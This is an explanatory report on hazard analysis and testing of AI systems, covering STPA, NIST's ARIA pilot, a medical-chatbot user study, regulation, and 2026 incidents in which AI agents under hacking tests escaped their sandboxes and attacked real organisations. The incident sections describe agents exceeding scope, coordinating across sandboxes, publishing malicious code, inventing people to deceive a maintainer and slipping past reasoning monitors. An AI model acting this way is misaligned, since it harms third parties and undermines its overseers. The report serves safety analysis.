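System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a method that engineers use in aviation, rail, defence and the car industry. Leveson and Thomas (2018) give directions for it in their *STPA Handbook*. Many older methods look for parts that might break. STPA looks at who or what gives commands in a system, and asks how each command could lead to harm, even if every part works as its designers intended. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, describes four steps:

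1. **Name the losses and hazards.** A loss is an outcome that the people affected find unacceptable, such as a death. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if conditions around it are bad enough. Reversing a hazard gives a constraint, which is a rule the system must keep.
2. **Draw who controls what.** A controller can be a person, a team or a program. The drawing shows the commands each one gives (control actions) and the information it gets back (feedback).
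3. **List the unsafe control actions.** For every command, the analyst asks whether it could cause a hazard in four ways: nobody gives it, somebody gives it when it does harm, it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or it stops too soon or lasts too long.
4. **Work out the scenarios.** The analyst asks why each unsafe control action might happen. The cause may be a broken part, missing feedback, conflicting goals or a controller's mistaken belief about what is going on.

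The third step makes the method systematic because the analyst asks the same four questions about each command. An analyst who asks only "what could go wrong?" will mostly think of familiar failures.

### A worked example: sorting patients' messages

An imaginary hospital lets patients message it through a website. A language model sorts each message into an urgent or a routine queue. Nurses aim to read urgent messages within 15 minutes and routine ones within two working days. The patient gets an automatic reply saying that a nurse will read the message.

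The analysts start with one loss, a patient dying or suffering lasting injury because help came too late. The hazard is that a message describing an emergency goes unread for more than 15 minutes. The constraint is that a nurse must read every such message within 15 minutes. The analysts then draw the control structure, shown here as a table.

| Controller | Control action | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
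| Manager | Decides how many nurses read messages | A weekly report on waiting times |
| Assistant | Marks a message urgent | None |
| Nurse | Calls the patient or sends an ambulance | What the patient says on the phone |
| Patient | Waits, or calls an ambulance | The automatic reply |

The drawing already raises some worries. The manager may learn of a backlog a week late, and a patient who reads the automatic reply may decide to wait when they should call an ambulance. In the third step, the analysts examine each control action in turn. The next table covers the assistant's control actions.

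| Type | Unsafe control action | A scenario that would cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The assistant leaves an emergency in the routine queue | The patient mentions sweating and a heavy arm at the end of a message about moving an appointment |
| Given when it does harm | The assistant marks more messages urgent than the nurses can read | Somebody sends hundreds of invented emergencies |
| Wrong time or order | The assistant marks an emergency urgent only after the patient answers a question | The patient is too ill to answer |
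| Stopped too soon | The urgent mark disappears before anyone has helped the patient | The software clears the mark when a nurse opens the message, and then an alarm calls the nurse away |

To test reliability in the first scenario, testers collect past messages that doctors confirmed as emergencies, keep the patients' own spelling and digressions, and run them through the assistant. If it misses none of 300 randomly chosen emergencies, the hospital can use the rule of three to estimate that the miss rate is below about 1%. If one message in 200 describes an emergency, staff must search about 60,000 old messages to find those 300. For the third scenario, testers can leave the assistant's questions unanswered and time how long it takes to mark the message urgent.

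The second scenario leads to a security test. Suppose the nurses can read 40 urgent messages an hour and normally receive ten. If an attacker adds 100 an hour, the queue grows by 70 an hour. A patient who reports a real emergency after the first hour will wait about an hour and three-quarters. The assistant may have sorted every message correctly, since each one describes an emergency. A red team that scored only its answers would then find nothing wrong. The testers therefore use ordinary patient logins on a copy of the system, try to fill the urgent queue, and measure how long a nurse takes to reach a test message from a patient in real danger. If the hospital responds by limiting messages per account, it must also check that the limit doesn't block a patient who writes three times because they are getting worse.

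The fourth scenario calls for a design change. The software should keep the urgent mark until a nurse records having spoken to the patient, and alert a second nurse if nobody has done so within 15 minutes. No prompt to the model would have revealed this fault, but the analysts can see it in the plans, so the hospital can fix it without first running a test.

This example covers one of four control actions, and a real system has many more. *Safety Analysis of eVTOL Operations based on STPA* (2025), a study of electric air taxis in British airspace, listed 317 unsafe control actions. The researchers analysed only the 110 most important ones in the fourth step, and still ended up with 432 safety requirements.

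### An application to frontier AI

Mylius applied STPA to a published scenario from an outline of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. In the scenario, an AI company uses an agent for its own research without knowing whether it can trust the agent. Other programs and human reviewers check the agent's work, and a team can shut the agent down. Mylius listed 18 hazards and focused on the loss of the company's confidential code.

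The resulting scenarios had organisational as well as technical causes. In one, the team notices a leak but delays the shutdown because managers want the research finished and security staff lack the authority to insist. In another, a command to clear the agent's memory fails because of a bug, and the system doesn't check whether it worked. A red team that only prompted the model would have no reason to examine either problem.

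According to Mylius, AI companies' published safety frameworks mention workshops and discussions with experts but no systematic way of finding hazards. The exercise shows that STPA can be applied to such a system and produces specific causes to investigate. It doesn't show that a company would otherwise have missed them, because the original outline was not meant to be complete, Mylius worked from a description instead of a real company's system, and another systematic method might have found the same causes. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) also adapts STPA to AI, and reports that it can detect sources of harm in both a system's development and its operation.

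### Two other methods

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from the parts of a system. Engineers list how each part could fail and what would follow. In one version, they score each failure's severity, probability and difficulty of detection from 1 to 5, then multiply the scores. This can give rare disasters a low priority. A fatal but unlikely failure might score 5 × 1 × 2 = 10, while a frequent nuisance scores 2 × 4 × 2 = 16 and gets attention first.

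At the hospital, FMEA would probably reveal that the assistant can misread a message or that a server can crash. It seems less likely to reveal the flood of false emergencies, in which every part works as intended. Mylius makes a similar argument for STPA, but the evidence is mixed. Sulaman and colleagues compared the two methods on a collision-avoidance system for cars and found similar results. STPA may have a larger advantage in systems that depend more on people and organisations, but one comparison on a car system isn't enough to show this.

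An algorithmic impact assessment focuses on the people a system affects. Before launch, the organisation typically answers questions about whom the system will make decisions about, whether they can challenge a decision, whether anyone can reverse it, and whether some groups will do worse than others. In some places the law requires this. The hospital would have to consider whether patients who write in a second language wait longer, and how people without internet access would get the same care. STPA analysts could overlook both problems if nobody had listed unequal care as a loss. But an official filling in a questionnaire might write "nurses review urgent messages" without asking what happens when a nurse has to leave to answer an alarm. The hospital could use the assessment to decide which losses to analyse, then use STPA to trace how they might occur.

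### When people use the model

All these methods depend on assumptions about how people will behave. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested the assumption that a chatbot with good medical knowledge will help people make better medical decisions. The Oxford-led study recruited 1,298 adults in Britain.

Three doctors wrote ten medical scenarios, including one in which a student suddenly gets a terrible headache. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, on a five-point scale from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three language models or to a control group, whose members could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group searched the internet or relied on what they knew. Each of the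 four groups gave 600 responses.

The researchers also gave the scenarios straight to the models. The table compares those results with what the models said in conversation with participants.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when working alone | Mentioned one in conversation with a participant | Chose the right course of action when working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
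| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

In their final answers, participants in every model group named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right course of action less than 44.2% of the time. The control group chose the right action about as often, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times higher.

The failures came at two points. The models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time when tested alone but only about 69% of the time in conversation, partly because people left things out. In 16 of 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the first message gave only part of the necessary information. Participants then failed to use much of what the models told them. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct, and 38.7% of the conditions in people's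 final answers were correct, so participants did little better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. In one case, two people described the symptoms of a bleed in the brain in very similar words, but the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Cheaper tests did not predict these results. Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 exam questions about the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions while the people using it scored below 20%. The researchers also replaced the participants with language models that played patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did, and their scores on each scenario showed no relationship to the real participants' scores. A developer who uses simulated patients to save money could therefore get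 a falsely reassuring result and look for problems in the wrong scenarios.

The study has limits. The researchers collected the data between August and October 2024, and today's models are much more capable. Better models might ask better questions, but we can't tell from the study whether they do. The participants were paid £2.25 to act out a scenario, so they didn't have real symptoms or the fear that goes with them. Even when working alone, the models chose the right action only 56.3% of the time, so better communication would not have been enough. Still, the hospital would repeat the mistake that Bean and colleagues warn about if it tested its assistant on tidy case notes written by doctors.

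### NIST's ARIA programme

NIST set out to combine different kinds of evidence in its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme. The *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) describes three levels of testing. Model testing checks whether an application can do what its developer claims, red-teaming puts it under stress, and field testing looks at how people ordinarily use it.

*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports on the pilot, for which five organisations submitted seven applications. The tasks were harmless substitutes for more serious ones. One application had to discuss television series without giving away the plot, which stood in for protecting private or dangerous information. Another planned meals around a user's diet, and a third gave travel advice. The testers counted it as a failure when an application revealed something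 forbidden or withheld something allowed.

*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) reports that 457 people enrolled in the red-teaming, which was open to any adult living in the United States. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) gives detailed results for three applications, including the opinions of 51 red-teamers and 19 field testers. Trained annotators also judged the conversations. The researchers converted everything to a scale from 0 to 10, where a higher score means a greater risk that the application is unreliable or unfit for its purpose.

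| Level of testing | Travel advice | Television | Meal planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red-teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall (the highest of the three) | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

Each application scored highest at a different level of testing. If NIST had relied on red-teaming alone, it would have found the three applications much alike and missed the meal planner's poor result in model testing. This is only weak evidence for using all three levels, because the scores have no margins of error and the meal planner's model test consisted of eight set prompts, one of which asked for hamburgers and hot dogs "the more raw, the better". NIST also warns against using the scores to rank the applications, which did different tasks.

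Greenberg and colleagues offer several explanations for why the meal planner scored 6.30 in model testing but 2.03 based on its field testers' own answers. The testers may have missed faults that the annotators noticed, the application may cope badly with scripted prompts, or the prompts may not resemble what people really ask. If users are missing faults, the application is more dangerous than they think, but if the prompts are unrealistic, it may be safer than the overall score suggests. In one set of 741 judgements on whether an application had broken its rules, even the annotators couldn't tell in 111 cases.

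The pilot's field testing also did not measure impact. Participants chatted with an application and reported in a questionnaire how likely they were to cook the meal or take the trip. Nobody checked whether they did, or whether the meal made anyone ill. NIST has continued the work and published a planning manual for ARIA-style evaluations in September 2026.

### Questions from inception to retirement

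Field testers see a product only after its owner has decided to build it. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta want red-teaming to start much earlier. They propose red-teaming the whole system at seven stages, alongside the usual tests of the model. The table applies their proposal to the hospital.

| Stage | A question for the hospital |
|---|---|
| Inception | Would hiring two more nurses solve the problem without AI? |
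| Design | Does the assistant guess when it is unsure, or pass the message to a nurse? |
| Data | Do the example messages include patients who write little English? |
| Development | Who could tamper with the software the assistant is built from? |
| Deployment | If an update fails, do messages still reach a nurse? |
| Maintenance | Would anybody notice if the assistant slowly began to miss more emergencies? |
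| Retirement | Who deletes the old messages, and what happens to patients who still write to the old address? |

Majumdar and colleagues want a project's backers to state at inception what the system must never do, which is close to naming losses in STPA. They also want design reviewers and model testers to use each other's findings. For example, if the design review shows that nurses rely on the urgent mark, the model's testers should concentrate on missed emergencies. The hospital should reconsider which patients can safely use the assistant if those testers find that it misreads slang.

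The proposal's main advantage is that it raises the question at the inception stage, when a hospital can still choose to hire nurses instead. But asking the question will achieve little unless someone with the power to stop the project has to answer it.

Majumdar and colleagues don't report a trial of all seven stages. They acknowledge that departments that rarely work together would have to cooperate, that suitable tools don't yet exist, and that methods from computer security may not transfer well to AI systems that behave differently from one run to the next. They also use the name "red-teaming" for much that engineers would call design review or hazard analysis. If the term covers everything from questioning a budget to deleting backups, customers will learn even less from a company's statement that it has red-teamed a product than they did when Jessica Ji complained in 2023.

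### What about models with no fixed purpose?

The hospital can name its losses because it knows what the assistant is for. A developer of a general-purpose model doesn't know this, because customers may use the same model to sort patients' messages, mark homework and book flights. Khlaaf and Myers West's argument that safety depends on the setting seems to imply that nobody can analyse such a model at all.

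The usual reply is that developers and deployers (the organisations that put a model to use) should divide the work. In the hospital example, the hospital could analyse the system itself, since the reliability test needs its messages, the flood of false emergencies matters because of its staffing, and the urgent mark vanishes because of a fault in its software. The developer didn't have to foresee these problems, but it does have to tell the hospital how the model was tested and warn it before changing the model, because the hospital will then need to repeat its reliability test. Developers can also analyse their own use of a model, as in Mylius's scenario.

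General tests are still useful. In GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, NIST's Mark Przybocki says that the pilot covered problems that could arise in many sectors, such as misinformation and flawed reasoning. Later versions will let an agency or industry adjust the scores to the risks it will tolerate. UMBC (2026), a university in Maryland, reports that NIST is also seeking comments on a four-stage framework to help organisations design tests around their own risks.

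In practice, the division of work can leave gaps. Kennedy and colleagues say that companies building on a model may be unable or unwilling to test it thoroughly, and may trust the developer instead. Most people who can run large-scale expert tests work for the AI labs. Kennedy and colleagues, several of whom work for Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that runs public red-teaming exercises, propose using such exercises to give smaller companies access to testers with varied backgrounds. These exercises would still not examine the hospital's queues.

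The reply also fails when no other organisation stands between the developer and the public. When somebody at home asks a chatbot about chest pain, the developer is also the deployer. The developer can't analyse every use, but it can see from its own records what people commonly ask about, and start with the uses where mistakes would do the most harm. The Oxford study shows that researchers can test one such use in detail without considering all the others.

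### Does impact analysis prevent harm?

Good evidence shows that impact analysis finds problems. The air taxi researchers narrowed their results to 124 high-priority requirements, 56 of which exposed gaps in aviation regulations, policies or procedures. It is much harder to show that finding such problems leads to fewer injuries.

Mylius cites a trial at Google in which two engineers spent five months, part-time, applying STPA to the reliability of a service. They found defects and concluded that doing the analysis earlier "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". That would be a large benefit for little work, but the engineers were judging with hindsight, which makes the causes of an accident easier to recognise. John Thomas, who co-wrote the account of the trial, also co-wrote the STPA handbook.

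Aviation regulators have also examined the method. *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) describes a joint project of civil aviation authorities, and *Regulator Evaluations of STPA in Aviation* (vanHoudt and Thomas, 2025) lists participants from American, European and Brazilian agencies. Experts can judge whether a method is practical and whether the hazards it identifies are plausible, but finding out whether it prevents accidents would require comparing similar projects that did and did not use it.

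Such a comparison would have to be very large, because serious accidents are rare. Suppose that 2% of hospitals using a message-sorting assistant have a serious incident each year, and that STPA would cut this to 1%. A one-year trial would need about 2,300 hospitals in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Smaller experiments could answer part of the question. Researchers could plant design faults in a system's plans and count how many each method finds, much as Anthropic planted a hidden objective in a model for auditors to discover. Mylius suggests that an AI company assign one or two people to apply STPA to a single threat, compare the hazards they find with those the company already knew about, and record the cost. If STPA added nothing important, the company could stop there.

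Critics also object that STPA is slow and depends on the analysts' judgement. Mylius replies that a company can start with its worst losses, and that it rarely has enough data on severe AI accidents to calculate their probability anyway. Both replies are reasonable, but neither ensures that anyone acts on the analysis. Mylius therefore recommends tying the analysis to action, a lesson from the official review of the loss of a British military aircraft in Afghanistan.

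It is easier to check whether a particular change has worked. Before and after changing its software, the hospital can count how many urgent messages go more than 15 minutes without a nurse contacting the patient. If the number doesn't fall, the analysts have misunderstood the cause or the nurses have found a way around the new rule.

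## The 2026 break-ins caused by tests of AI agents

Testing an AI agent can harm people who are not part of the test. In 2026, AI agents attacked real organisations during tests of how well they could hack. Testers usually switch off a model's safeguards for such tests and rely on the test environment to contain it.

The evidence suggests three kinds of cause. The test environment may be faulty, for example because a connection is open or a task has no solution. The model may behave badly by going beyond its task or ignoring signs that its target is real. The testers may not have planned for effects on outsiders or decided who should stop the test.

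### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether an agent can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with no direct internet access. The agents sometimes needed to install software, so OpenAI let all the sandboxes use one internal store of software packages. The store had security flaws that OpenAI didn't know about, and agents in separate sandboxes could use it to leave messages for one another.

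METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Roughly 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

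According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face's live service, copied four private code repositories and obtained credentials for other internal systems. They also misused accounts or systems belonging to customers of two other companies. Paubox reports that Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with its public models or datasets.

According to ITPro, Hugging Face noticed the attack first, when its AI detection tools flagged it. The company announced the breach on July 16. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether the breach had affected its own data. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were involved until July 20, after an alert about its internal systems.

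OpenAI had earlier warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and noticed agents reaching the internet against the rules. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a June 27 alert that responders traced to the agents' message board. On-call staff decided the test could continue. On July 5, responders discovered that agents had taken control of the package store. OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed its hacking tests on July 7, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

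Impossible tasks made the problem worse. No model had ever correctly answered 198 of the tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. METR cites a higher estimate from ExploitGym's creators, that 30% to 40% of the targets can't be attacked in the intended way. Both figures could be right if agents got some correct answers by forbidden methods.

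The agents were also at fault. They had instructions to use only the intended flaw, but METR found that they recognised the attack as out of scope and joined it anyway. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded the research model for exploiting its surroundings, and that this behaviour became more common during one training run. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI concluded that alignment had failed as much as security.

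The two investigations differ on why the agents broke in. OpenAI says they were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. METR thinks they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked, so that they could fake a convincing pass. The difference matters to test designers, because keeping the answers off the internet would remove only the first reason for breaking in. METR's account is provisional, because its team spent only six days at OpenAI and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to analyse most of the material.

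### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure on July 21 prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases from capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into an imaginary organisation's network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. A fourth case emerged later. The instructions told the models that they had no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which built the environments.

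| Model | Harm outside the test | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third parties' systems | Attacked after it was unable to abort its task |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Downloaded a real company's user data and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real and continued, in all four runs |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package on PyPI, which 15 real systems ran, and entered a security company's database | Kept saying that it was in a simulation |
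| Internal research model | Broke into a company's application after scanning about 9,000 targets | Stopped when it concluded that the target was real |

The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by July 30 hadn't noticed the break-ins. PyPI's automatic checks removed the malicious package after about an hour. Anthropic's first search missed the Opus 4.6 case, which dated from January. Staff found it in August while collecting transcripts for METR, which is to investigate all four incidents. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

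Anthropic initially judged the break-ins to be closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because the models had been misinformed and seemed to believe they were in a simulation. In September it withdrew that judgement, saying it had relied too much on what the models said they believed. Its researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the transcript and changed the evidence it was given. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm, but hardly changed what it did until the proof was unambiguous, when it stopped.

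In another experiment, the researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same computer output without the earlier history. The copies were much more likely to read it as coming from a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards continuing the task, and that the model was reckless about harm.

When researchers restarted the internal research model, it usually went on attacking, so it may originally have stopped by chance. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when they added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. A clear statement of which systems were in scope, which none of the original instructions contained, might therefore have prevented some of the damage.

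Meta confirmed a similar incident, reported in CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). Google also confirmed that its model had entered real companies' systems during tests. The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) reports that three companies were affected.

### The UK institute's test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a hacking challenge 122 times in July with seven models. It deliberately gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a skilled human attacker. The sandbox protected AISI's other systems, as intended, but in ten runs agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations.

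In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an open-source project and invented several people to press a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but says harm was sometimes only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being alert. AISI's security team noticed unusual network traffic on July 28, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped every run within an hour.

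Several models faced similar conditions in this test, which helps to separate the effect of the model from the effect of its surroundings. The table combines AISI's figures with a count of the Mythos 5 runs in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) |
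| Five other models | 44 | 0 |

All these models could reach the internet, so that access alone can't explain why Mythos 5 misbehaved so much more often. Part of the gap may be due to skill, since weaker models may be unable to carry out such an attack. Faulty instructions also led some agents to believe that the task had no permitted solution, and some models may have had more of these runs than others. But AISI saw the same behaviour in some runs where the agent had everything it needed to solve the task properly.

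In October AISI published the results of replaying the incident in simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for thinking its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. AISI (2026) also reports that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attack.

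Newer models behaved better in the replays. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this is due to better training or to the models' awareness of being tested. More replays of the same kind may not settle this, because they would also be simulations and the models could correctly suspect so.

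### Weighing the three causes

| Incident | Faulty surroundings | Model's conduct | No adequate plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Strong evidence: a flawed shared service and impossible tasks | Strong evidence: agents knew the attack was out of scope | Strong evidence: staff let the test continue after an alert |
| Anthropic | Strong evidence: an open connection nobody knew about | Strong for Mythos 5; weaker for Opus 4.7, which responded to signs that it lacked permission | Strong evidence: no stated scope and no live monitoring that could step in |
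| AISI | Partial: faulty instructions in some runs, but the internet was on by choice | Strong evidence: large differences between models | Strong evidence: no limits on contact with outsiders and no monitor built for the test |

Faulty test environments and the models' conduct both help explain the break-ins. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened in a sealed environment, which is almost certainly true. But in a later simulation of the Mythos 5 case, that model was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Sealing the environment would have protected the public without making the model any safer to use elsewhere.

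The lack of a plan has received less attention than the models' behaviour, although it contributed to all three organisations' incidents and is the easiest cause to remove. On June 27, two weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI's staff had the facts they needed to stop the test, but no rule required them to. AISI admits it accepted the risk of open internet access for earlier models and did not reconsider soon enough as models improved.

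### Testing the test environment

A test environment has software, permissions, users and operators, so it needs the same security testing as the bank's assistant. A security team at OpenAI could have asked what an agent could reach if it took over the package store. Somebody at Anthropic could have checked before each exercise whether the machines could connect to an outside address.

Testers also need to analyse how a test could affect people who never agreed to take part, such as the maintainer whom Mythos 5 tried to deceive. Harm too rare to show up in a short trial can still occur several times over many thousands of runs. Someone must therefore have the authority to stop a test and know which signs mean it should be stopped.

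Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out rules for outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards against hacking:

- The sandbox has no internet access by default, and testers verify this before every evaluation.
- The model first tries to escape under close supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox, and must stop and report if it succeeds.
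- Testers confirm that each task has a solution.
- The prompt gives limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", and not as claims about the environment that may turn out to be false.
- A live monitor alerts a person and ends the run if the model goes out of scope.

AISI says that staff must now justify giving a test access to the internet, and that it is adding both live monitoring and checks that tasks are solvable. iTnews reports that AISI has also scanned about 40,000 old transcripts for similar behaviour.

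OpenAI removed the package store from its test environment and is adding two independent layers of network controls for high-risk work. It has also expanded a system that monitors agents' reasoning and actions. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. OpenAI says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

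These are the organisations' own accounts. METR's August investigation did not cover OpenAI's planned fixes. Monitoring a model's reasoning may not be enough. When Anthropic tried new monitors of this type on its incidents, they missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. Anthropic reports better results from its live monitors, which block dangerous actions before they take effect.

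### How realistic a test must be

Strict isolation can make a test less informative. An agent without its usual tools may look less capable than it is, and a model that recognises an artificial setting may behave differently in a real one. In Anthropic's simulation, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, so their 30% rate may not carry over to real systems. The accidents also revealed behaviour that Anthropic's pre-release tests had failed to predict. Anthropic had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and contained signs of both simulation and reality.

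This objection is weaker for tests of ability than for tests of conduct. To measure hacking skill, testers can copy real software, tools and documents into a sealed network, where the agent can attack realistic targets without reaching a stranger's computer. If a test needs the live internet, Anthropic's rules allow it only after the company and the tester have assessed whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that goes out of scope.

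How a model will behave is harder to test safely, because testers can't let it attack a stranger to find out whether it would. Simulations still provide some evidence, particularly when a model attacks after being told that its target is real. Tests should also include the instructions and software that customers use. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that these could make agents more than 100 times less likely to compromise systems outside the task. Its July test left them out, so the results exaggerate the danger from the finished product. However, the results show what an unreleased model could do inside the company.

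## What laws and standards require, and who does the testing

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that defined AI red-teaming as a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system, often in a controlled environment and together with the developer. The order listed harmful or discriminatory output, unforeseen behaviour, limitations and risks from misuse as examples. Developers of the most powerful models had to tell the government their red-team results and how they protected their training process and model weights, but the order didn't require them to test those protections. The Trump administration revoked the order on its first day in office, as the law firm Lewis Brisbois notes in *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity*.

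The rules that have followed ask for different kinds of test, and some don't apply yet.

| Rule | Who must comply | What it asks for | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Adversarial testing, risk assessment, incident reports, cybersecurity | Since August 2, 2025; fines possible since August 2, 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Developers of high-risk systems | Accuracy, consistency, resistance to faults and attacks | From December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products |
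| EU AI Act, Article 27 | Public bodies, private providers of public services, some lenders and insurers | An assessment of effects on people's rights | From December 2, 2027 |
| California's SB 53 | Large developers of frontier models | A published account of how they assess catastrophic risks | Since January 1, 2026 |
| US Executive Order 14409 | Nobody; developers may volunteer | Government tests of hacking ability | Signed June 2, 2026 |

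### The EU AI Act

Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes a model has this risk if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer must evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, and assess and reduce risks that could affect the EU as a whole. It must also report serious incidents and protect both the model and its physical infrastructure from attack.

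The Act doesn't define adversarial testing, so a company could try to meet that requirement with a week of prompting, as Jessica Ji feared in 2023. The duty to protect the infrastructure partly closes this gap, but Article 55 doesn't require a developer to measure how often its model gives honest users wrong answers, unless those errors could do harm on a very large scale.

Developers may do the testing themselves. *Recital 114* of the Act calls for evaluation before a model first reaches the market, through "internal or independent external testing". A voluntary code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply, asks them to bring in independent evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has searched and can't find anyone qualified.

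Article 15 comes much closer to the wider testing that earlier sections describe. High-risk systems must perform consistently throughout their life and cope with faults in their environment. They must also resist attacks, including data poisoning, tampered pre-trained components, deceptive inputs and attacks on confidentiality. Developers must state the system's accuracy in its instructions for use. Article 9 requires them to test against measures and thresholds set in advance. If that requirement applied to general-purpose models, it would answer Mowshowitz's complaint about Anthropic's biology tests.

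However, Article 15 gives no figures. It requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and systems that are "as resilient as possible", and leaves the measurement methods to later work. Nolte and colleagues, in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, find shortcomings in both Article 15 and Article 55, and want technical standards to connect the legal terms with those researchers use. For example, researchers often use "robustness" to cover both accidents and attacks, while Article 15 deals with faults and attackers in separate paragraphs.

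The Act's list of high-risk uses also produces some odd results. It includes credit scoring and the sorting of emergency patients, so Article 15 would probably cover the imaginary hospital's message-sorting assistant but probably not the imaginary bank's chat assistant, even though that assistant can send money. This gap is nearly the reverse of the one Ji complained about, where a definition built around chatbots would leave out programs that score loan applications. The bank would still have to test its computer systems under a separate EU law on the resilience of financial firms.

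*Article 27* applies to organisations that use high-risk systems. According to The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.27*, such an organisation must describe where it will use the system, who will be affected, how their rights could suffer, how people will oversee the system and what the organisation will do if something goes wrong. It must then notify the authorities of the results, but an organisation such as a public hospital could complete all these steps on paper without testing anything.

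Articles 15 and 27 of the EU AI Act would have applied from August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed them a few days earlier. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives December 2, 2027 as the new date for stand-alone high-risk systems. The EU's most detailed requirements for reliability and poisoning tests therefore do not yet apply.

### The American rules

California's SB 53 mainly regulates what companies disclose. Its strictest requirements apply to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks, meaning roughly those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. With each new model, they must summarise the results of these assessments and explain how far outside evaluators took part. The law doesn't require any particular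 test or the use of outside evaluators. It also covers risks from a company's internal use of its models.

A company that breaks its own published framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. This gives the framework legal force, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less. A watchdog has already alleged that OpenAI violated the law with its release of GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI disputes (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

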